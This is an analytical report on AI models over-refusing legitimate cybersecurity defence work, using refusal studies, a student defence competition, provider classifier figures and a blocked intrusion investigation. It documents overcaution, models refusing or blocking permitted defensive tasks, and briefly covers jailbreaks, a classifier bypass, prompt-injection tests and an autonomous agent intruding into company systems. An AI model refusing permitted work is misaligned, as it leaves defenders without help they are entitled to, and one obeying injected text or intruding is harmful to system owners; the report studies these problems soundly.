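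Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate on harmless tasks can vary widely with the choice of tasks. The model refused under 1% of routine tasks, even after 20 earlier refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) tested a reasoning version of the model on harmless tasks that each mirror a harmful one, and that version refused 34% of them. A low error rate on tasks involving bank balances and file lists is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate on security work.

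### How agents can err in both directions

The same study shows the tradeoff between refusing harmful tasks and accepting harmless ones. Working as plain agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused no tasks, harmful or harmless. When Agarwal and colleagues added an optional safety check and a tool for refusing, both models refused over 90% of the harmful tasks, but also 19% and 24% of the harmless ones, respectively. Training made Phi-4, a cautious open-weight model, refuse less often. Its refusal rate fell from 43% to 19% on harmless tasks and from 94% to 88% on harmful ones.

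More caution can also make an agent less useful without any visible refusal. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples of safe agent behaviour, which raised its safety score at the start of a session from 44% to 91%. But its accuracy on multi-step tool tasks fell from 64% to 17%, because it largely stopped calling tools.

The findings on weakened refusal and over-refusal are compatible because the same model can accept some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. A refusal threshold that works in conversation may produce both errors in tool use. In conversation, most of the evidence about harm is in the request itself, but an agent may learn only from a later record whether the user has permission or whose system an action will affect. If the agent relies on how dangerous a task looks, it will rate some forbidden tasks as less dangerous than some permitted ones, and no single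 threshold will separate the two groups. Mistral Large 3 may be an example. In the comparison by Asif and colleagues, it had the highest over-refusal rate of the 13 models and also carried out the largest share of prohibited actions, at 58%.

This explanation fits the results, but none of these studies reports refusal rates for the same harmless request with and without tools. They show that agents stop or fail at a lot of permitted work, but not that tools are the cause.

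### Changing only the tool output

A direct test would keep the request, the tools and the tool call the same and change only what the tool returns. For example, the request could be to list the commands that one account ran overnight. The log would contain routine maintenance in one version and an intruder's commands in the other. The request is legitimate and the agent should answer it in both versions, so any consistent difference in refusals would come from the tool output. The logs would need the same length and layout, since the injection probes in the previous section relied on such features.

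*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) kept the web address the same, changed the request, and recorded whether the model fetched the page, whose text it could not see beforehand. Seven open-weight models fetched it for 95% to 100% of harmless requests and for 8% to 90% of harmful ones. In a further test, making the requested action neutral changed the fetch rate by 19 percentage points on average, and making the topic neutral changed it by 8. This is mildly encouraging for someone who asks a harmless question about a hostile subject, but it does not show how the model reacts after reading the page. The models also wrote a refusal alongside about a third of the tool calls they made for harmful requests, so a test should record what the agent does as well as what it writes.

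Two experiments changed only the tool's output. Takehi and colleagues replaced their zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, and models failed to refuse at almost the same average rate (34.0% and 34.2%). This suggests that calling a tool matters more than what it returns, at least for pictures, but neither output was meant to be more alarming than the other. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a study of unanswerable questions, found a much larger effect. When the search tool returned an explicit refusal instead of irrelevant passages, three agents declined to answer 83.7% of the time, up from 24.4%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the rate rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A tool's output can therefore strongly affect whether some agents stop, but these agents were responding to missing knowledge rather than apparent danger.

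The closest paired design is *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change to the instruction, the environment or a tool, so that the agent should complete one and stop or ask for clarification in the other. In 97 pairs, the agent can discover the reason to stop only by using its tools. For example, a file's own data may give its version as 2024 while the official register gives 2025. Across 17 models, agents acted in 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed and held back in 59.1% of the others. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs.

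When agents wrongly carried on in the 97 pairs, they had already seen the reason to stop in a tool result 74% of the time. This is limited evidence that alarming outputs rarely make agents stop, because an intruder's commands, unlike a conflicting date, may look very much like the material that safety training teaches models to refuse.

In AgentAbstain, the agent should always stop when a tool returns a troubling result. Defenders also need tests of the opposite case, where the result looks dangerous but the agent should continue. Yang and colleagues include permitted tasks that look dangerous, but they change both the instruction and the environment, so their results cannot show which change made the agent refuse. No published test seems to give an agent the same legitimate security request with a harmless log and with a real attacker's log, then compare how often it refuses.

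## Refusals of defenders' requests in a cyber defence competition

No one has run that paired test yet, but Campbell and colleagues have studied how models respond when real defenders ask for help. They analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one prompt and one answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. The researchers counted every refusal as a false positive because every student was defending systems in a sanctioned event.

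| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama-3.3-70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |
| With attack vocabulary | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
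| Without a statement of authorization | 11.6% |

Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse defenders' requests because they resemble attacks, and that telling a model one is authorized makes a refusal more likely. Some of the evidence for these conclusions is much thinner than a reader would expect from the total of 2,390.

The three models refused 291 times in total, so each conversation must contain one model's answer, and each model answered only part of the set. The paper does not report whether the three received the same prompts. If they didn't, some of the gap between Claude and Llama may come from what the students asked each model.

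### Counting refusals by their wording

A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a list of typical refusal wording, such as "I'm unable to" or a reference to guidelines. The list also includes warnings such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about firewall rules could easily advise a student to block potentially malicious traffic, and the program would count that as a refusal. Such wording is probably most common in answers about malware and hardening, which have the highest refusal rates in the table.

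Three of the researchers checked the program by labelling 200 answers themselves. The program flagged 50% of these as refusals and the researchers flagged 35%, with agreement on 80% of the answers. Therefore, 35 of the 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and it missed 5 real refusals.

The 200 answers cannot be a simple random sample, so they don't show that the published rates are upper bounds, as Campbell and colleagues infer. A random draw from a set with 12.2% flagged would contain about 24 flagged answers, but this one contained 100. If the researchers took half the sample from flagged answers and half from unflagged ones, the program missed refusals in about 5% of the unflagged half. Across the whole study, that would mean about 105 missed refusals, which would almost exactly offset the roughly 102 answers wrongly flagged as refusals. The overall rate of 12.2% could then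 be roughly right even though many individual labels were wrong. These errors would affect comparisons between small groups of prompts more than the overall rate.

According to the paper, the 12.2% figure includes vague and deflecting answers as well as flat refusals. But its lead author, Campbell (2026), describes the 12.2% as outright refusals in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* and writes that the rate would rise if degraded answers were included.

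### How much attack vocabulary explains

The study counts a prompt as containing attack vocabulary if it includes any of eleven words: exploit, payload, shell, bypass, crack, brute, dump, pivot, c2 (short for the "command and control" of hacked machines), obfuscate or evasion. Models refused prompts with these words 2.72 times as often as prompts without them.

The two groups are the prompts with and without these words. Campbell and colleagues call them semantically equivalent, but they didn't pair similar requests or add the words at random. A student who writes "payload" may be asking for something different from one who doesn't, and the model may be reacting to that difference.

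The published rates also reveal how few prompts contained these words. If *x* is the share that did, then

30.5*x* + 11.2(1 − *x*) = 12.2

and *x* is about 5%. In whole numbers, the only counts that fit all the rates are 36 refusals among 118 prompts with an attack word and 255 among the 2,272 without one. A standard significance test on these counts gives a chi-square of 37.2, almost the same as the 37.3 in the paper.

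Nearly nine in ten refusals therefore involved prompts with none of the eleven words. If models had refused the 118 prompts containing those words at the same rate as the rest, there would have been about 23 fewer refusals, lowering the overall rate only from 12.2% to 11.2%. The link between vocabulary and refusal is still real, since on these counts the 95% interval for the ratio of refusal rates is about 2.0 to 3.7. The interval would be somewhat wider if some students sent several versions of the same request.

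The appendix gives the word list but no counts, and the list is another reason for caution. It omits "malware", "ransomware" and "vulnerability", and because the program looks for whole words, it probably misses "exploits" and "payloads" too. Many refused prompts in the larger group may therefore have contained alarming language. The list also catches routine, harmless administration, such as writing shell scripts and dumping databases.

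Campbell and colleagues then trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse, using different kinds of information. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the classifier ranks every refused prompt above every answered one.

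| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and all annotations | 0.842 |
| Embeddings only | 0.827 |
| All annotations | 0.669 |
| Which model answered | 0.623 |
| Attack vocabulary and stated authorization | 0.572 |
| Type of task | 0.569 |

An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The annotations are the study's labels for each prompt, such as its task type and whether it contains an attack word.

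It may seem odd that words which nearly triple the risk of refusal are almost useless for predicting it. The explanation is that they are rare. For a yes-or-no signal, the AUC is

1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

where *a* is the share of refused prompts with the signal and *b* is the share of answered prompts with it. Attack words appear in 36 of the 291 refused prompts (12.4%) and 82 of the 2,099 answered ones (3.9%), which gives an AUC of 0.54. Adding stated authorization raises it to about 0.56, close to the published 0.572. The ratio of 2.72 describes a small group of prompts, whereas the AUC also covers the 95% in which none of the words appears.

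Campbell's own results show that even the identity of the model predicts refusal better than vocabulary does, although Campbell calls vocabulary the strongest signal in the data.

Because the embeddings predicted refusals well, Campbell and colleagues suggest that models refuse prompts whose meaning is close to harmful content, whatever the exact words. Refused prompts do tend to resemble each other. Of the ten prompts most similar to a refused prompt, 32.7% were refused, compared with 12.3% for an answered prompt. But about two-thirds of a refused prompt's closest neighbours were answered. Embeddings also capture subject and phrasing, so the result shows that refusals depend on the text, but not that they depend on closeness to harm. Campbell and colleagues call that an open question. Near-copies could also have inflated the AUC, if the same request went to several models or a student sent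 it twice with small changes.

### Refusals by type of task

Campbell and colleagues emphasise that models refused the most important work most often. But their text does not give the number of prompts for each task, and as few as 7 refusals among 16 prompts would produce the 43.8% refusal rate for system hardening. The low AUC for type of task suggests that the heavily refused categories were small.

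Hardening's top ranking for refusals is also surprising. Hardening means tightening settings and closing off unneeded access, which requires little attack vocabulary, so the paper's main explanation does not fit it well. One possible cause is that the program mistook helpful answers for refusals.

The 0% refusal rate for log analysis comes partly from how the study sorts prompts, so it offers limited reassurance to anyone whose agent reads logs. A program checks each prompt for keywords from eight categories in a fixed order, with log analysis last, and assigns the first category that matches. A request to search logs for signs of a breach counts as incident response, and one that mentions passwords counts as credential management. The log analysis category holds only the remaining prompts, which are probably the least sensitive ones about logs. The 0% is therefore compatible with Hugging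 Face's experience, in which hosted models blocked the analysis of a real intrusion.

Campbell also reports that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when a student described damage already under way, but gives no figures. The refusal rate for incident response, where such prompts are probably common, was 18.9%, well above the average.

### Stating that one has permission

Surprisingly, models refused prompts with a statement of authorization more often (21.8%) than prompts without one (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suggest that the statement may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive, or that the model may have learned that attackers often claim to be security researchers in jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training.

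The program searches for eleven phrases, some of which are weak signs of permission. "Blue team" and "authorized" are fairly clear, but "our network", "competition" and "defender" also count. A question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus software built into Windows, could therefore be counted as a statement of authorization.

This group is also small. The published rates imply somewhat more than 130 prompts, while the published chi-square fits about 110 better. Either way, the result is based on roughly 25 to 30 refusals.

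The paper's highest refusal rate is 50.0%, for prompts with both an attack word and a statement of authorization, compared with 28.7% for those with only an attack word. These rates match 5 refusals out of 10 prompts and 31 out of 108. With only 10 prompts, the true rate for the first group could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If authorization made no difference, five or more of the ten prompts would still be refused about 15% of the time. The 50.0% rate is therefore far too uncertain to show that stating authorization strengthens the effect of attack words.

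Students also choose when to mention permission. They have more reason to do so when a request sounds dangerous, or when a model has just refused an earlier version of it. In both cases, mentioning permission would correlate with a higher refusal rate without causing it. A collection of single exchanges cannot show whether a prompt was a second attempt.

The study's better evidence comes from a test in which a language model reworded refused prompts to remove the statements of authorization but keep the technical request. The refusal rate for the group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, a difference of about ten prompts. According to the appendix, Campbell and colleagues rewrote only refused prompts, so the rate could fall but not rise. Models often answer the same prompt differently on another try, so some of those ten might have succeeded if sent again unchanged. A fair test would send every prompt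 several times, with and without the statement, including those the model answered at first.

The one example in the appendix shows how hard such rewriting is. A student preparing for a competition try-out asked Llama for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and Llama refused. The rewritten request changed "competition" to "challenge" and gave the aim as improving skills instead of training "cyber athletes". Llama answered it in full. Both versions describe an exercise, so it isn't obvious that the rewriting removed a claim of permission. The program could also be used for either attack or defence, so it counts as defensive only because a student asked for it.

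The appendix introduces the rewriting as a way to show that attack words cause refusals, but it reports a result only for authorization. All the evidence for the claim about attack words therefore comes from comparing different prompts.

### Later tests of claimed authority

A study of legal work comes closest to repeating the authorization result, and it avoids the original's main weakness by comparing identical requests. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 harmless prompts about subjects such as violence and crime. They gave four small open-weight models each prompt by itself, after a sentence in which the user claims to be a defence lawyer, and after one in which the user claims to be legal counsel at a national supreme court. They switched off the randomness in the models' answers, so chance variation between runs could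 not explain the results.

Both claims significantly raised the refusal rate of Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the 1,000 prompts without a claim, and the small changes in its refusal rate were not significant. Across the models, the increases ranged from 2-fold to 20-fold.

Kucherenko and colleagues also included an actual jailbreak, which told the model that the usual restrictions did not apply. Gemma and Apertus refused more often after the polite legal introductions than after the jailbreak. This suggests that the two models were not simply mistaking claims of authority for jailbreaks, since an actual jailbreak would then be expected to cause at least as many refusals.

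Kucherenko and colleagues also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. The task resembles an agent's work because the request is innocent and any alarming content is in the document. The table gives the refusal rates for the English versions.

| Model | No introduction | Supreme court introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 69.0% |
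| Apertus 8B | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Llama's 18.8% refusal rate shows that a model can refuse ordinary work on a disturbing document even if the user claims no special role. The near-zero rates for Gemma and Qwen show that a model of similar size can avoid such refusals. The introduction's effect also varied by language, raising Apertus's refusal rate from 1.1% to 19.3% in French but only from 0.8% to 2.5% in German.

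These results make it more believable that stating a professional role can cause refusals, at least in some small models. They do not establish that this happens in security work or in the large models that most defenders would use through a provider.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* describes a request to search a company's cloud storage for files that seem to contain passwords, download them and erase the recent activity logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical. This is a single request, but it illustrates the paper's case for having models judge the actions themselves, since an attacker can easily leave out a suspicious introduction.

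Models may handle permission better when it comes from the surrounding software instead of the user's own words. *SudoBench* (2026) tests ten models on authorization signals from software, such as a header stating that a caller is not authenticated or a list of the actions a user may take. Claude Opus 4.7 judged the reasons for 500 refusals sampled from 3,015 correct ones. It attributed 359 (71.8%) to the authorization signal and 50 (10.0%) to something unrelated, and found the other 91 unclear.

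Recent models can therefore detect when permission is missing. Defenders need models to treat permission as a reason to help with dangerous-looking tasks, and a sample of correct refusals cannot show how often they do. The sample does suggest that the failure Campbell and colleagues describe may depend on where the statement of permission appears, and a provider or employer can check identity outside the prompt.

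### Effects on the teams and their attackers

A refusal might delay a student for the few seconds it takes to reword a request, or it might lead to the loss of a server. Campbell and colleagues write that they calculated the correlation between each team's refusal rate and its competition score, but they do not report the result. There is therefore no evidence from this competition that refusals lowered any team's score.

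Such a correlation would have been hard to interpret anyway. Stronger teams might meet more refusals because they attempt more advanced work, and still win, while weaker teams might meet more because they rely more on AI. Collections of single exchanges also leave out what the student did next, so it is unknown how many refusals students overcame by trying again.

Attackers in the competition also use AI. The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that Dan Borges, who co-wrote the study, attacked a student team at the 2026 event with AI agents running on his laptop. The study lacks data on refusals of attackers' requests. A record of how often such agents refused, and what the attackers did about it, would allow a comparison with the defenders.

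*nccdc nationals 2026*, an attacker's account of that year's final (qweary, 2026), mentions that Anthropic entered a defending team made up entirely of Claude agents, alongside the ten student teams. The study cannot show what such an agent does when malware arrives in a tool output.

### False refusals on other security prompts

Before the competition study, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of security tests from Meta. They defined the false refusal rate as the percentage of harmless prompts that a model refuses because it mistakes them for unsafe ones. They wrote borderline prompts on cybersecurity subjects, including defence, that might look malicious but show no bad intent. They had in mind requests such as help with scanning a network's ports, which is sometimes legitimate.

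Several models had false refusal rates below 15%, but CodeLlama-70B, a coding model, had a rate of 70%. It had also improved markedly at refusing requests to help with attacks and nearly matched the best models on that test.

The similarity between the competition's 12.2% and Bhatt and colleagues' "below 15%" means little, because they wrote borderline prompts for their study, while the competition prompts came from students at work. Borderline prompts should produce more refusals than the everyday questions that probably make up much of a competition. Both studies found that models of the same period can differ greatly in how often they refuse. This is a reason to doubt that refusals are an unavoidable side effect of safety training, although some of the less cautious models may also have helped attackers more.

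Researchers have studied refusals of harmless requests less than compliance with harmful ones. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen collections of malicious coding prompts, mentions the false refusal rate but places it outside its scope. CyberDualEval, the 2026 benchmark described earlier, covers both errors.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the competition study with models from that year. Newer models have long since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, and may be more or less willing to help with security work. Even a repeat with current models would miss blocks by safety classifiers if it counted refusals using the same list of phrases, which detects only trained refusals.

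## What providers say they block and how often

Companies that run safety classifiers can count their blocks directly. Anthropic has published the rules its cyber classifiers should follow for Claude Fable 5 and several figures from 2026 on how often the classifiers intervene.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic trains the classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment for the general public |
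|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, developing or debugging malware, evading antivirus software, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, dark web research, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
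| Benign use | Log analysis, incident response, threat hunting, malware reverse engineering, patching | Allow |

An engineer who asks what an intruder did overnight is doing log analysis and incident response, so blocking the request would be a mistake under Anthropic's rules. The company says any blocks of benign work are likely to be false positives.

Anthropic classes reverse engineering malware as benign but debugging it as prohibited, although analysts often run a sample in a debugger to see what it does. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as evading defences, but blocks them anyway because they can do so much harm.

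The rule on finding vulnerabilities originally depended on what other models could do, so Anthropic could consider a request less risky once a competitor released a better model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September update, describes a simpler rule. Anyone may use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, but classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. Malware usually arrives as a compiled program, so a request to find a flaw in ransomware's encryption to help victims recover their files seems to fall under both the benign category and the blocked one.

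The system card also uses "false positive" only for blocks that Anthropic did not intend. If the classifier stops a penetration tester who has the owner's permission, Anthropic counts the block as correct, because it intends to block all penetration testing by the general public. The tester loses as much time as someone blocked by mistake, but a drop in Anthropic's false positives would not mean fewer blocks of this kind.

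### Why Anthropic blocks requests it thinks are harmless

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are very unlikely to be harmful. This safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic expects a minor jailbreak to unlock only those requests.

Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. At the June release, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to make the model available safely and quickly, and that it hoped to reduce false positives later.

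Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions, because waiting for more precise ones would have delayed general release by weeks or months (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It then rewrote the rules that define harmful and harmless biology and retrained the classifier. By August, biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests.

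Much of the early overblocking in biology therefore came from the rush to release rather than from limits on what a classifier can learn. Overblocking in security may be harder to fix this way, because an incident responder's files contain a real attack, while many of the biology questions that Anthropic now allows are about everyday health and look nothing like weapons research.

### The figures from June to November

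Anthropic's main figures for 2026 count different things.

| Date | Change | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched | Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback |
| 30 June | New cyber classifier announced | Over 99% | Attempts at one reported bypass that the classifier blocks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 released | About 60% fewer | Cyber false positives and, separately, interventions per session in Claude Code |
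| 9 November | Fable 5.2 released | About 60% fewer | All cyber blocks, compared with Fable 5.1 |

The launch figure covers fallbacks for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). The Hacker News, a security news site, points out that the figure includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper bound on total disruption but does not give a false-positive rate. Anthropic published the figure on launch day and called it early data, so it does not cover the public's later use of the model.

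It was also out of date within weeks. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension, it had a new classifier that blocked over 99% of attempts at a bypass reported by Amazon researchers. That figure applies only to this bypass, not to attacks in general. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

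Anthropic described the September improvement using two measures. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis of the release, lists 60% fewer cyber false positives and about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the fall in false positives, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports the fall in interventions. The two measures need not fall together, because allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code would reduce interventions even if the classifier made as many mistakes as before.

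The system card describes a test closer to defenders' work. Anthropic sampled cyber-related sessions with two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, but more than Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The sample could understate how often defenders are blocked, because the language model might not count a session full of exploit code as purely defensive, and some defenders may already have stopped using the older models for such work.

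According to the same document, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin than it would otherwise choose, because the model is more capable. A wider margin can still come with fewer false positives if the classifier separates harmless from harmful requests more accurately.

The November figures come from early testing in Claude's chat app, Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Pogorelec (2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*) reports that Fable 5.2 made about 55% fewer blocks overall than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If those two subjects account for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity, but the published figures are rounded, so the share could be as low as about half. The listed products do not include the programming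 interface through which a company would normally run its own security agent.

### Why the two 60% reductions do not multiply

The September and November cuts of 60% can't be combined into a single fall of 84%, because the September figure is for false positives and the November figure is for all cyber blocks.

Suppose Fable 5.1 made 100 cyber blocks, 60 of them false positives and 40 correct. On the same requests, Fable 5.2 would make 40 blocks. The published figures would fit if these were the 40 correct blocks, leaving no false positives, but also if all 40 were false positives. In the second case, false positives would have fallen only from 60 to 40, and the total fall since Fable 5 would be about 73%.

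Anthropic considers Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's. If that means Fable 5.2 still stops every harmful request that Fable 5.1 stopped, all the blocks that disappeared were unnecessary. At least 60% of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks would then have been unnecessary, including those that Anthropic made on purpose as part of the safety margin. This inference is rough, and it fails if "robust" refers only to resistance to jailbreaks or if people used the two models for different work.

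Even a correct rate may become outdated. In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test on academic questions, seconds0 warns that Anthropic can change the classifier on its servers without changing the model.

### How an average can hide security work

In an invented example, security work makes up 2% of a provider's sessions. The classifiers block something in 60% of those sessions and in 1% of the rest. The average is:

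0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218

If security work made up 2% of a provider's sessions and most of those sessions hit a block, the provider could still truthfully report that it blocks something in about 2.2% of all sessions. Security work would account for 55% of the affected sessions. Even if the classifiers interrupted every security session, the average would rise only to about 3%. Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% is therefore compatible with almost any block rate for defenders, if they are a small enough share of users. The security-testing company CovertSwarm made the same point the day after the launch in *Claude Fable 5*, writing that for people in security work "that 5% is the job". It offered this as a comment, not a measurement.

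A falling average can be just as misleading. If the provider in the example removed every block outside security work, the average would drop by 45%, to 1.2%, with no benefit to defenders. Anthropic's separate figures for cyber blocks are more informative, but they group blocks by the classifier that fired rather than by the user's job. Since the cyber classifier also interrupts ordinary coding, much of the improvement may have gone to programmers.

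Outside tests of Fable 5 found blocks concentrated in certain subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a test in which the model scored 74.92% overall when refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its accuracy fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the higher figure is its accuracy on the questions it answered, the model refused about 40% of the set.

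The same article reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted answers to Opus 4.8. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards affected about 15% of the tasks. That is at least three times the share of sessions Anthropic reported at launch, which might be expected because the test involves demanding technical work.

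Providers can report how concentrated their interventions are. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate for a different safeguard, which was meant to limit help with developing advanced language models. Anthropic expected the safeguard, which it withdrew within 48 hours, to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of their traffic. The same two figures for the cyber classifiers would be far more useful than a session average.

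Comparing companies would also require a common definition of a block. For example, a count of fallbacks would miss delays from OpenAI's extra checks. The companies' policies also moved in different directions in September. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fable 5.1 sucht Lücken, Astra wird eingehegt* that on the day Anthropic opened Fable 5.1 to searches for vulnerabilities, OpenAI gave its forthcoming Astra model its highest cyber-risk rating and narrowed access. A defender could therefore meet fewer obstacles at Anthropic and more at OpenAI that month.

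### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic gives vetted users Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026). Comparing the two can therefore show how much the safeguards reduce capability.

paddo reproduces Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in subjects such as physics simulation, formal proofs and graphics-chip performance. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". None of the subjects paddo lists is computer security, so the loss appears to come from false alarms on unrelated technical work.

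The size of the loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors were independent, the 95% interval for the gap would run from slightly below zero to almost 11 points. The uncertainty may be smaller because both versions attempted the same tasks. The word "earlier" in Anthropic's explanation also suggests that the released safeguards would lower the score less than the tested ones. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable a zero wherever the safeguards intervened, although a customer with fallback would have received an answer from another model.

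On security tasks, the classifiers intervened so consistently that Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8, the fallback model. How much a defender loses from this switch depends on the task. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which models look for flaws in open-source software and try to exploit them, Mythos 5.1 made some progress in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%. Mythos 5.1 took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, while Opus 5 did so on 4. A weaker model can be almost as good at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. However, Opus 5 is newer than the fallback model, so a defender who gets Opus 4.8 may lose more. OSS-Fuzz is also weak evidence of how well a model reads logs or reconstructs an intrusion.

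### Whether the request or the tool output triggers a block

A defender needs to know whether a block came from her own words or from the files her agent read, because she can reword only her request. Anthropic's headline percentages do not separate the two. In its cyber safeguards, a probe sends anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. An intruder's commands in a log could plausibly set off either the probe or the model.

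Anthropic's prompt injection tests offer some indirect evidence. paddo reports that the company ran them on Fable 5.1 with its normal safeguards on. On an indirect-injection benchmark from the AI security company Gray Swan, about half of the coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with 23% of all runs. Tool outputs with planted instructions may have triggered many of these fallbacks, but some coding tasks might have triggered the classifier without any planted text. Running the same tasks with clean tool outputs would show how many did.

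Fallback can also make an agent easier to manipulate. In another of these tests, with a stronger attacker, 64% of requests went to a fallback model. Some attacks on the fallback models succeeded, but none did among the 2,826 answers that Fable 5.1 gave itself. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the classifier may have sent the most dangerous attacks to the fallback models and left Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Still, if a log containing an intruder's instructions sets off the classifier, a model that is easier to manipulate may end up reading them.

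## Case reports of blocked investigations and of malware written to be refused

Case reports sometimes show the cause of a block more clearly than Anthropic's percentages do. In the best-documented case, Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 intrusion, the request was ordinary incident response and the files were full of an attacker's commands.

### The Hugging Face investigation

From 9 to 13 July, an autonomous AI agent moved through Hugging Face's production systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agent's actions, 7,677 of them from Saturday 11 July. Most of the actions failed. To find out what the agent had reached, Hugging Face had to put the actions in order, list the credentials they touched and separate real damage from decoys. Doing this by hand would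 have taken days, so the company gave the log to its own AI agents.

These agents first ran on commercial models hosted by their providers, whose safeguards blocked many of the requests. Hugging Face's first disclosure, on 16 July, did not name the models. Its fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the models "refused a large part of that work". According to noze, the safeguards treated taking an exploit apart the same as launching one. Anthropic classes such work as benign, so most of these blocks were probably mistakes under its own rules.

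The timing may have made the refusals more likely. Fable 5 had returned less than two weeks before the intrusion ended, with the new cyber classifier that flagged more harmless requests. If that classifier was responsible, Hugging Face used Fable when it was unusually strict, and Anthropic has since reduced its cyber blocks. Hugging Face could check by sending the same requests to Fable 5.2. However, the classifier may not explain the refusals by Opus. Those refusals also suggest that fallback would not have unblocked the investigation, because Fable 5 normally passed blocked requests to a version of Opus.

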